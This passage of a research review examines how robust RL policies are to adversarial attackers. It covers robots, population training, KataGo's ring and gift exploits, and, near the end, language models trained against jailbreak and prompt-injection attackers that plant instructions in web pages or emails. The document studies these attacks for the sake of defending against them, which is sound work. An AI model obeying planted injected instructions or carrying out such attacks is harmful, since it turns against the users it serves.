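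The single-attacker result is strong evidence of overfitting. The attackers from other seeds all stayed within the threat model, so the policies' worst-case returns must have been far below those on the diagonal. These attackers also did more damage than each policy's own attacker, which is striking because that attacker had trained against the policy throughout.

The result for three attackers is less certain because each cell in that table averages the policy's return against all three attackers from a seed, which can hide a weakness against one of them. If a robot scores 3,000 points against each of two attackers and zero against the third, the cell shows 2,000.

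The population's attackers may also have been weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total number of training steps the same for every population size, so each of three attackers had about a third of the experience of a single attacker trained alone. They acknowledged that weak attackers could explain the even results in the table. They also expected larger populations to contain under-trained attackers that the policy would learn to exploit.

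### The evidence from mass and friction

They answered this by testing the policies without any attacker, on robots with altered bodies. The validation tests varied the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole robot. On Hopper, both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times their normal values. On the other two robots, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal and friction from 0.1 to 0.9. Eight held-out tests gave some body parts or the floor the highest friction in the range and everything else the lowest. The last column of the table covers policies trained with domain randomisation, which draws a new mass and friction from the validation range for each training episode.

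| Robot and tests | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
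| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The Hopper validation tests give the strongest evidence for training against a population of attackers. Training against three attackers raised the return by 73 per cent compared with ordinary training, while training against one lowered it by 7 per cent. On the held-out Hopper tests, though, a single attacker also helped, raising the return from 472 to 913. This gain was about two-fifths of the gain from three attackers. On Ant, the differences between one, three and five attackers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

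The averages also combine very different tests. On five of the eight held-out Hopper tests, training against one attacker gave returns of about 1,150, and training against three gave about 2,200. On the other three tests, returns were about 560 after training without an attacker, about 500 with one and about 600 with three. Higher returns were possible on those tests, since domain randomisation reached almost 1,700 on all of them. On Ant's two hardest tests, training against one attacker gave slightly higher returns than training against three, but the returns varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

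Domain randomisation did surprisingly badly on HalfCheetah, given that its policies had trained on exactly the conditions in the validation tests. Vinitsky and colleagues found that these policies did well at very low friction and badly elsewhere. When the researchers moved the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

These results partly answer the worry about weak attackers. No attacker took part in the tests, so the higher returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah must come from the policies. But weak attackers that push in varied ways could teach a robot to cope with a slippery floor without preparing it for a strong attacker. A more direct test would pair the policies trained against one attacker with attackers from the populations. If those attackers did as much damage as single attackers from other seeds, they would not be weak.

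The experiments also don't establish why a population of attackers helps. It may come closer to the randomised attacker that the wind example requires, or it may raise the chance that at least one attacker is strong. On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven attackers, the most that fitted in their machines' memory. The held-out return rose with up to three attackers and then tended to fall as more were added.

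Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, worked out the mathematics of the second explanation. If each attacker is an independent draw with probability q of being close to the strongest possible one, the chance that at least one of m attackers is close is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If q is 10 per cent, this chance is 27 per cent with three attackers and 65 per cent with ten, and it reaches 95 per cent with 29. Attackers that learn against the same policy are not independent draws, so the actual chances could be quite different.

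### Later tests of population training

Dong and colleagues also retested the population method with ten attackers that push on the robot's body, then tested each policy against new attackers from ten seeds. The table gives the normalised returns under these new attackers. TRPO is an older relative of PPO.

| Learning algorithm and robot | One attacker | Ten attackers, all equally | Ten attackers, worst three |
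|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, Hopper | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| TRPO, HalfCheetah | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| TRPO, Walker2d | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| PPO, Hopper | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The population method clearly beat the single-attacker method only on Hopper with TRPO. With PPO, the single-attacker method did better on Hopper. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, which was 0.36 for the population method on HalfCheetah with TRPO.

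Dong and colleagues blame the population method for maximising the policy's average return over all its attackers, which gives the most damaging ones too little weight. If nine of ten attackers in the wind example blow from the north, bracing for north earns 9 on average and crouching earns 7, so the robot still learns to brace. In each round, Dong and colleagues' method trains the policy against only the three attackers currently doing the most damage, and updates only those three. It did much better than the plain population method in all six comparisons.

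Another version, tried on Hopper, updated all ten attackers in every round. Its policy failed even against the strongest attacker in its own population, so a good average on the diagonal would not have been enough reason to trust it.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used larger populations of opponents and gave every opponent as much training as the policy itself. The opponents were other players in the same game. One game was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag. For comparison, they trained policies by self-play, in which a policy learns by playing against itself. They then trained new attackers against the finished policies, using five seeds for the policies and three attackers for each.

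Attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to win more often than they lost against self-play policies, and almost twice as many against policies that had trained with 80 opponents. This protection took a lot of computation, because the defender had to train 81 networks for 25 million steps each, about 2 billion steps in total. Each additional opponent also helped less as the population grew.

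Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies on average. Against self-play policies, they did worse with further training, so the self-play policies looked more robust at a budget of 50 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play policy is less stable. If they are right, some of the apparent robustness of self-play comes from poorly trained attackers.

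In their other game, Simple Push, two players compete to be nearer to a target that only one of them can identify. Population training made the policies significantly more robust, but two opponents worked as well as 16. Czempin and Gleave think the game has only a handful of broad strategies, so a few opponents are enough to cover them. How many opponents a task needs may therefore depend more on the number of ways to attack than on the number of readings and motors the agent has.

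Work on pools of opponents has continued, with mixed results. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) adapted Lanctot and colleagues' growing pool to robust training against attackers that can change a disturbance only by a limited amount between steps. *DiffFP* (2025), which proposes another way to learn competitive behaviour, notes that population methods need more computation, depend on careful tuning of the attackers and give diminishing returns as the population grows.

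One comparison even favoured training against one attacker at a time. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (April 2026) trained a controller that turns two wind turbines so that the front one takes less wind from the one behind. An attacker falsified the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. The first method trained each new controller against only the latest attacker. The second trained it against a pool of all earlier attackers and random noise, picking one at random for each episode. The third trained one controller and one attacker at the same time.

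Quick and colleagues took the best controller from each method and paired it with the strongest attackers. The controller from the latest-attacker method did best. Even in its worst pairing, it produced 7.9 per cent more power than turbines that don't steer their wakes. A controller trained only with random noise produced 39 per cent less. In most rounds, the pool gave the best results when there was no attack, so its variety did bring some benefit.

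This is a single small case, and Quick and colleagues warn that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results. Their tables also differ from a swap test, because within each method the controllers and attackers come from successive rounds of training. They show whether a controller has lost the ability to handle earlier attackers. Some had, including one from the latest-attacker method that could no longer run the turbines properly without an attack.

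### Attackers that a swap leaves out

In a swap table, only the attackers on the diagonal have trained against the policy they face. Czempin and Gleave make this point about Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment, which tests how policies handle unfamiliar attackers but not attackers that have learned to exploit them. A policy with a serious weakness can pass if no other policy in the table shares it, because the attackers trained against those other policies were never rewarded for exploiting it.

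Andam and colleagues found that the most damaging attacker settings differ between defences, which suggests that attackers need to fit their target. This evidence is only indirect, because they compared training settings rather than finished attackers. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, pairs trained agents with each other and separately trains a new opponent against a fixed agent to measure how often that agent can be beaten.

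The attackers in a swap table also come from one algorithm, so they may all miss the same weaknesses in a policy. If PA-ATLA policies on Hopper did learn to mislead PA-AD's gradient step, PA-AD attackers from other seeds would fail in the same way. The table would then show similar scores across attackers, wrongly suggesting that the policies are robust in general.

Research on cooperative games gives conflicting evidence on how much this matters. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested 176 policies from 22 implementations of algorithms for working with unfamiliar partners. The policies worked equally well with partners from the same implementation and from different ones. The paper also warns that a few failed seeds can distort a small table of pairings. With ten seeds, one failed policy is in a tenth of the pairings on the diagonal but a fifth of those off it.

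On the other hand, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found a task in which changing only how strongly training rewards random behaviour made partners incompatible. Both papers study partners with a shared goal. Attackers from different algorithms could differ more, as the gaps between SA-RL and PA-AD suggest.

For the hopping Walker2d agent, a swap test would still have been a quick first check. Pairing each of Liang and colleagues' 30 PA-ATLA policies with each of the 30 training attackers for 20 episodes would take at most 18 million steps, compared with 150 million to train them. The WocaR policies have no attackers of their own, but they could be tested against the PA-ATLA attackers to show how strong those attackers are. Grouping the PA-ATLA policies by gait would then show whether those that hop lose more reward when the attacker changes than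 those that walk.

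## New attackers trained against the finished policy

The attackers in a swap test were trained against other policies, so they can miss a weakness that only the tested policy has. To look for one, testers freeze the policy's weights and train new attackers against it from scratch. This is the most direct test for overfitting because it searches for a permitted attacker that does far more damage than the training attacker.

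Freezing the policy makes it easier to find a damaging attacker. During alternating training, the attacker has to keep up with a policy that changes after every batch of episodes. Against a frozen policy, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, as in SA-RL, so testers can run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for as long as they like, restart it with other settings and keep the most damaging attacker.

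A policy and its training attacker can reach a local Nash equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) expected new attackers to succeed even then, because a new attacker starts from random weights, which probably lie outside the region where small steps lead back to the same equilibrium.

The test is also realistic, because developers often freeze a policy before they release it. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that sells drones or legged robots and updates their policy only every few months or years. Between updates, an attacker can practise against the same policy.

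### Humanoid games in 2019

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained and released. The policies controlled simulated robots in two-player games. They had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and in Sumo a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.

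The attackers controlled the opponent's body but couldn't see the victim's weights or falsify its observations. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim, with different random seeds, and kept the best. Each attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. The only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

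In You Shall Not Pass, the best attacker won 86 per cent of games as the blocker, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it.

Strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner in You Shall Not Pass, where opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games. Gleave and colleagues also hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the readings of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The runner that couldn't see its opponent won 99 per cent of its games against the attacker, but its losses to a normal opponent rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The attacker therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, and it also set off unusual activity in the runner's network.

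The attack didn't work against every policy. An attacker that falls over in Sumo loses, so the humanoid attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attackers won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. Attackers also did poorly when Ant robots played Sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the opponent controls fewer of the readings an Ant receives (15 joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid). But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which could explain the result too.

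### Fine-tuning against one attacker

Gleave and colleagues then tried to defend the runner by training it further against the attacker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. Another runner, trained against either the attacker or a normal opponent, chosen at random for each game, lost less of this ability. The normal opponent beat it in 57 per cent of games, up from 48 per cent before this training.

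New attackers trained with the same method against the two fine-tuned runners won at least as often as the original attacker had before fine-tuning. The runner therefore won about 90 per cent of games against its training attacker but at most about 13 per cent against a new one, an overfitting gap of at least 77 percentage points. A weak training attacker can't explain the gap, because the same attacker had beaten the original runner in 87 per cent of games. Few other experiments measure both win rates and also test the training attacker on a reference policy.

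Fine-tuning helped somewhat, because the new attackers had to lie on the ground and trip the runner, whereas the first attacker made it fall without touching it. The new attackers also beat the original runner, so it could probably be tripped before fine-tuning too. Gleave and colleagues hoped that repeated rounds against a growing pool of attackers would remove more weaknesses. Their experiment added one fixed attacker to a policy that had already finished training, so it is weaker evidence about ATLA, whose attacker keeps learning.

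In later work on teams of agents, Ma and colleagues trained attackers that observed only part of the game. Retraining the victims against these attackers didn't stop the attack. Fine-tuning the victims, or switching between several policies, reduced the attack's success only moderately. Ma and colleagues suggest updating released policies regularly, which would give attackers less time to practise against each version.

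### What a test needs to report

When new attackers fail, either the policy is robust or the attackers learned badly. Readers can judge which is more likely only if they know how many attackers the researchers trained, how they tuned them, how long each one trained and how they chose the policy. Three studies show how much these choices differ:

| Study | New attackers per policy | Policy tested | Episodes per attacker |
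|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 5 | released by other researchers | 1,000 |
| Liang and colleagues | 230 | medium performer among 30 | 50 |
| Andam and colleagues | 2,328 | best under attack | 1,000 |

A few attackers can be enough to prove a weakness, as the five in the humanoid games were, but not to support a claim of robustness. *UACER* (2025), which trains robust policies with several critics, tests each final policy with one dedicated attacker. If that attacker does little damage, the result is hard to interpret unless the same training procedure has produced strong attackers against similar policies.

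Tuning the attackers matters as much as how many are trained. Gleave and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings on two of their games before training the final attackers. They trained those for 20 million steps because longer training improved them little. A curve of the policy's return against the attacker's training steps is the best evidence on training length. Czempin and Gleave found that some policies resist an attacker for a long time and then lose to it, so a test that stops early can rank policies wrongly.

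The choice of policy determines what the result means. Suppose three training runs of one method produce policies with lowest returns of 500, 1,500 and 4,000. The median, 1,500, is what a user of the method can expect, and the best, 4,000, is what the method can achieve with luck and careful selection. Liang and colleagues reported a typical agent, Nakanishi and colleagues tested the median of eight training seeds, and Andam and colleagues reported the best agent.

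Using the same attackers to choose the best policy and to test it also biases the final score. Some policies look good partly because those attackers happened to learn badly against them. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the policy with one batch of attackers and training another batch for the final test.

Averaging over more episodes gives a more precise estimate of the return. If the standard deviation of returns across episodes is 1,000, the average has a standard error of 224 over the 20 episodes that Nakanishi and colleagues used, compared with 32 over 1,000 episodes.

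### A test with 2,328 attackers

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested eight training methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They attacked each of the 24 resulting policies with 2,328 new attackers, whereas earlier work had used 30 to 216. The increase is a little smaller than it sounds, because Liang and colleagues had already used 230 across the three algorithms.

The 2,328 attackers come from 776 combinations of settings (144 for Robust Sarsa, 200 for SA-RL and 432 for PA-AD), each run with three random seeds. The settings include learning rates for all three algorithms and, for SA-RL and PA-AD, a bonus for trying varied actions. SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained for 2 million steps, as long as the policies did, and Robust Sarsa attackers trained for 200,000 or 1 million. Together, the attackers on one policy used about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as the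 policy's own training.

Testing all 24 policies took 33,168 processor-hours, or almost four years on a single processor. This total doesn't include training the policies or running the tests used to select them.

#### WocaR with and without smoothing

Andam and colleagues trained WocaR without the smoothing penalty, leaving only its worst-attack critic to make the policy robust. They also trained policies with smoothing alone and with both. Each cell below gives the natural return, then the lowest return under attack.

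| Robot | Critic alone | Smoothing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 → −89 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,786 → 4,397 |
| Hopper | 3,317 → 596 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 3,147 → 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 → 185 | 6,129 → 401 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

The WocaR that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 included a smoothing penalty, so the last column is the closer match to their method, and the first column doesn't refute their paper. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the policies in the last column kept more return than the 2,722 and 4,269 reported in 2022, even though they faced ten times as many attackers. On Hopper, the new policy kept less than half of the 2,390 reported in 2022.

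Even this comparison is only approximate, because the 2022 agents had memory (an LSTM) and the 2026 policies were small networks without it. Andam and colleagues also used newer versions of the robots and selected the best policy instead of a typical one.

The two papers disagree about which part of WocaR matters. Liang and colleagues found that their agents did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA even without the smoothing penalty, which both of those methods included. They concluded that the critic made the decisive contribution. Andam and colleagues trained ATLA and PA-ATLA without smoothing in their companion experiments, and there the critic alone had a lower worst score than either method on all three robots.

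The LSTM may explain some of this, since a policy with memory can compare a false reading with earlier ones. Alternatively, the 2022 attackers may have been too few or too poorly tuned to find the weaknesses of the agents without smoothing. Running the 2026 attackers against an LSTM policy without smoothing would help separate these explanations.

On Walker2d, the lowest return was 401 with smoothing alone and 4,444 with the critic added. RaC-SA, which has no such critic and adjusts the smoothing weight during training, reached 3,866, so the policy with smoothing alone may have had too little smoothing. Andam and colleagues tried smoothing weights of up to 0.1, while Liang and colleagues had tried weights of up to 1 for the same penalty, although differences between the two programs may make these weights hard to compare.

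#### What a return of 185 means

The returns also vary widely between episodes. WocaR's lowest return on Walker2d, 185, has a standard deviation of 1,907. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which is the average return over the middle half of the episodes, ranked by return.

If the robot fell early in 80 per cent of episodes, earning 185 each time, and earned 5,000 in each of the rest, the standard deviation would be about 1,930, close to the reported one. The interquartile mean would be 185, but the ordinary average would be 1,148. Liang and colleagues reported ordinary averages, so the method of averaging may explain part of the difference between their figures and the new ones, although a robot that falls this often still walks poorly.

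Andam and colleagues' appendix doesn't describe the robots' movements, so it remains unknown whether adding the smoothing penalty changed their gait.

#### Policies trained against an attacker

The companion experiments give more direct evidence about overfitting because they tested ATLA and PA-ATLA against the same large set of new attackers. Andam and colleagues left out the smoothing penalty that both methods usually include, so the scores reflect alternating training alone. ATLA was trained against SA-RL attackers and PA-ATLA against PA-AD attackers.

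| Policy and robot | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, HalfCheetah | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| ATLA, Hopper | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| ATLA, Walker2d | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA, HalfCheetah | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| PA-ATLA, Hopper | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| PA-ATLA, Walker2d | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |

In the 2021 and 2022 tables, ATLA and PA-ATLA each did better than the other under the attack algorithm it trained with. In these results, ATLA does better under both algorithms on Hopper, and PA-ATLA does better under both on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The clearest remaining sign of specialisation is on Hopper, where ATLA scores 1,452 under SA-RL but less than 900 under the other two attacks.

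The policies may still have overfitted to their training attackers. On Walker2d, new SA-RL attackers reduced the ATLA policy's return from 6,132 to 379, even though the policy had trained against an SA-RL attacker. Either it learned to resist only that attacker, or that attacker never became strong. The second explanation is plausible because training lasted only 2 million steps, compared with 5 million in 2022. The table gives returns under new attackers only, so it can't show how much each policy overfitted. Testing each policy against its saved training attacker, and then testing that attacker on another policy, would have taken very little extra compute.

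### Which attack did the most damage

Liang and colleagues called PA-AD the strongest existing attack. They tested six kinds of policy on four robots, and PA-AD gave the lowest return in 21 of the 24 cases. SA-RL did so in the other three and Robust Sarsa in none.

Andam and colleagues' results also cover 24 policies but look very different. The table shows how often each algorithm gave the lowest return, and how far above the lowest return a tester would have ended up by using only that algorithm.

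| Attack algorithm | Lowest return | Average excess if used alone | Largest excess | Processor-hours per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 13 policies | 195 | 1,064 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 8 policies | 119 | 1,505 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 3 policies | 126 | 782 | 935 |

Robust Sarsa's lead comes mostly from small differences in return. For 15 of the 24 policies, returns under the two most damaging algorithms differed by less than 100 points, often by so little that chance could have decided the order. On HalfCheetah, for example, RADIAL's returns under the three algorithms were 4,028, 4,037 and 4,033. Among the other nine policies, SA-RL did the most damage to four, PA-AD to three and Robust Sarsa to two.

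PA-AD's average excess is also close to SA-RL's and smaller than Robust Sarsa's, and its largest excess is the smallest of the three. It rarely produced the lowest return, but it usually came close. The exception, in the companion experiments, was the PA-ATLA policy on Walker2d, which had been trained against PA-AD. Testing that policy with PA-AD alone would have overstated its robustness by more than 2,100 points.

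Several differences between the studies could explain why PA-AD did less well in 2026. Liang and colleagues trained 30 Robust Sarsa attackers per policy, compared with 432 in the new study. Their policies also had a memory, which may have made Robust Sarsa's step-by-step attack less effective. Finally, they included Ant, a robot with 111 readings, which gives PA-AD an advantage over SA-RL. PA-AD may still be the strongest attack on robots with many readings.

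The way Andam and colleagues selected their policies doesn't seem to explain Robust Sarsa's 13 lowest returns. They kept the policies with good natural returns, then attacked these with 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discarded the policies that did badly. This should have favoured policies that resist Robust Sarsa, which makes the result more surprising.

Testing with a single "strongest" attack is therefore risky. Running only Robust Sarsa and SA-RL would have found the lowest return for 21 of the 24 policies, with about a third of the total computation. But on Walker2d, these two attacks only reduced the return of the policy trained with RaC-Mono, a method that tries to improve the worst-case return at every update, to 2,667, while PA-AD reduced it to 1,603.

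### How many attackers are enough?

How many attacker settings a test needs to try depends mainly on how rare the strong attackers are. About a fifth of Sun and colleagues' PA-AD settings badly damaged an ordinary PPO policy on Walker2d. At that rate, 14 random settings have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one that does such damage. Only one of their 216 SA-RL settings did comparable damage, and a random selection of 30 would have had a 14 per cent chance of including it.

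Andam and colleagues trained Robust Sarsa attackers against PA-ATLA policies, using either the full grid of settings or 7, 14, 28 or 56 settings drawn at random from the same range of values. None of the random selections produced a stronger attacker than the full grid, but the larger ones came close. This is roughly what we would expect, because the chance of including one of the strongest 5 per cent of settings is 30 per cent with seven random settings and 94 per cent with 56.

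A few dozen settings per algorithm may therefore be enough for a reasonable estimate, at least with Robust Sarsa. They are less likely to be enough when only one or two settings work, and testers don't know in advance how many will.

The best attack settings differ between training methods, so reusing settings that worked well against an earlier policy would save time but may miss the strongest attacks. Andam and colleagues attacked policies from six methods with the same 432 PA-AD settings and listed the strongest 5 per cent, about 22 settings, for each method. The overlap between lists was low, measured as the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On this measure, two lists of 22 that share 11 settings would score 11/33, or a third.

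Some of that could be chance, because the same settings can produce a strong attacker with one random seed and a weak one with another. Comparing lists from two sets of attacker seeds on the same policy would show how much is due to chance. Either way, testers can't rely on a short list of proven settings.

One check is to plot the lowest return found so far against the number of attackers trained. If the last few hundred attackers haven't lowered it, more of the same kind probably won't either, though a different kind might. The 2026 grid varied many settings but gave every SA-RL and PA-AD attacker 2 million steps, so it couldn't find any that need 10 million to learn.

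#### Summarising thousands of attackers

With so many attackers, the choice of summary statistic can change which policy looks best. Andam and colleagues give an example with five policies and 432 PA-AD attackers. One policy never failed badly, but the mean and median favoured another, which a few attackers had reduced to very low returns.

They recommend the minimum or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return under the most damaging share α of attackers. With 2,328 attackers and α = 0.01, CVaR is the average over the 23 most damaging. On Walker2d, their method Advis scored higher than smoothing alone up to α = 0.02 and lower beyond that. Advis is the better choice if the main concern is a single skilled attacker, and smoothing alone may be better against a wider range of less damaging attackers.

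A drawback of CVaR is that it depends on how many weak attackers are in the test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attackers reduce a policy's return to 500 and the rest leave it at 4,000. At α = 0.01, the CVaR is 500. If the tester adds 1,000 more weak attackers, the CVaR rises to 2,250 because the worst 1 per cent now includes 10 strong attackers and 10 weak ones. The policy and its minimum return of 500 haven't changed.

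## New attackers against Go programs and language models

The best Go programs play far better than any human, so unfinished training doesn't explain their weaknesses. It may explain the weaknesses of the humanoid players that lost to new attackers in 2019, because those players were clumsy.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Visits measure the amount of search, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

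### An attacker that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. The attackers could make only legal moves, but they could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. They started from random weights and played weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger versions, then versions with more search.

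When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker trained against the protected program found a much more serious weakness.

This attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then captures the whole ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often drops only one move before the capture.

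The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman level. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker used about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

Yet the same attacker loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. No ranking by general strength would have revealed the danger. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't confined to KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

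### Three defences and the attackers that followed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker had lost all 50 test games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended versions, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

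*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table's last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the program.

| Defence | New attacker's method | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
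| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The program trained on ring positions never lost to the original attacker, but it lost most of its games to new ones. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December version. Another attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against the May version.

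The nine-round defence resembles ATLA. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved program. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained with. Unlike the robot in the wind, it kept its defences against the earliest attackers, because its training data included games from every round.

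The attacker from the ninth round, trained against the finished program, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Specialisation does not explain all of this gap, because the ninth attacker was probably also stronger in general. It trained for longer than the others and beat every earlier version of the program too. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did badly against the programs they had trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues think those attackers got stuck during training, which made the programs look more robust than they were.

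They also trained a separate attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. The defence probably also weakened ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat the defended program in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it learns a local rule for judging groups which fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program still lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original attacker and 78 per cent to a version of that attacker trained further against it, so convolution can't be the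 only cause of the vulnerability. A larger transformer might do better, since this program was weaker than KataGo and had much less training.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a later design that combines both kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues call it more robust but still vulnerable. They base that judgement on positions from the original attacker, and every defence in the table did much better against that attacker than against new ones.

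### New ideas and variants of old ones

A developer can't tell from a win rate of 65 per cent whether the attacker found a new weakness or the program never properly fixed the old one, so Tseng and colleagues read the games. Nearly all the reliable new attackers still captured a ring, but the details varied. One built a larger, more oblong ring, another kept the group inside it very small, and a third left many of its own stones one move from capture.

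These differences hardly matter to a human. In nearly every case, the right reply is to capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring, and an amateur can do this almost every time. The defended programs apparently learned to handle the kinds of ring in their training games instead of learning this rule, and that knowledge carried over poorly to rings with a different shape or interior.

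In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. A human would not offer the stones. KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, and its input even marked the moves that the rule forbids.

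An attacker's starting point affects what it finds. Most of the new attackers started from one that already captured rings, so it isn't surprising that they kept doing so. The gift attacker and the separate attacker used against the nine-round program both started from an early checkpoint that didn't use rings. The second of these learned to capture rings without starting from an attacker that did, so it is better evidence that nine rounds of training had left the original weakness in place.

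Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, since defending against any one fixed attacker took little computation. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

### How a language model trains against an attacker

A language model is also a policy. It observes the text so far and chooses the next token, which is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete response. A program or another model then scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The attacker can also be a language model, rewarded for making the victim misbehave. In a jailbreak, it plays a user who disguises a harmful request. In a prompt injection, it plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that the victim reads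 while working for someone else.

Several studies train both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward and A its advantage. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks. Four succeed and earn 1, and twelve fail and earn −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, they all earn the same reward, so neither model learns from that task. A defender that always beats a fixed set of attacks therefore learns nothing more from it, which is one argument for an attacker that keeps learning.

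Many developers still train models on fixed attacks. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a common practice in industry and research is to run an automated attacker against the original model and then train the model on the resulting attacks. *MAGIC* (2026) instead alternates between training the defender and the attacker, as ATLA does.

### Self-play against fixed attacks

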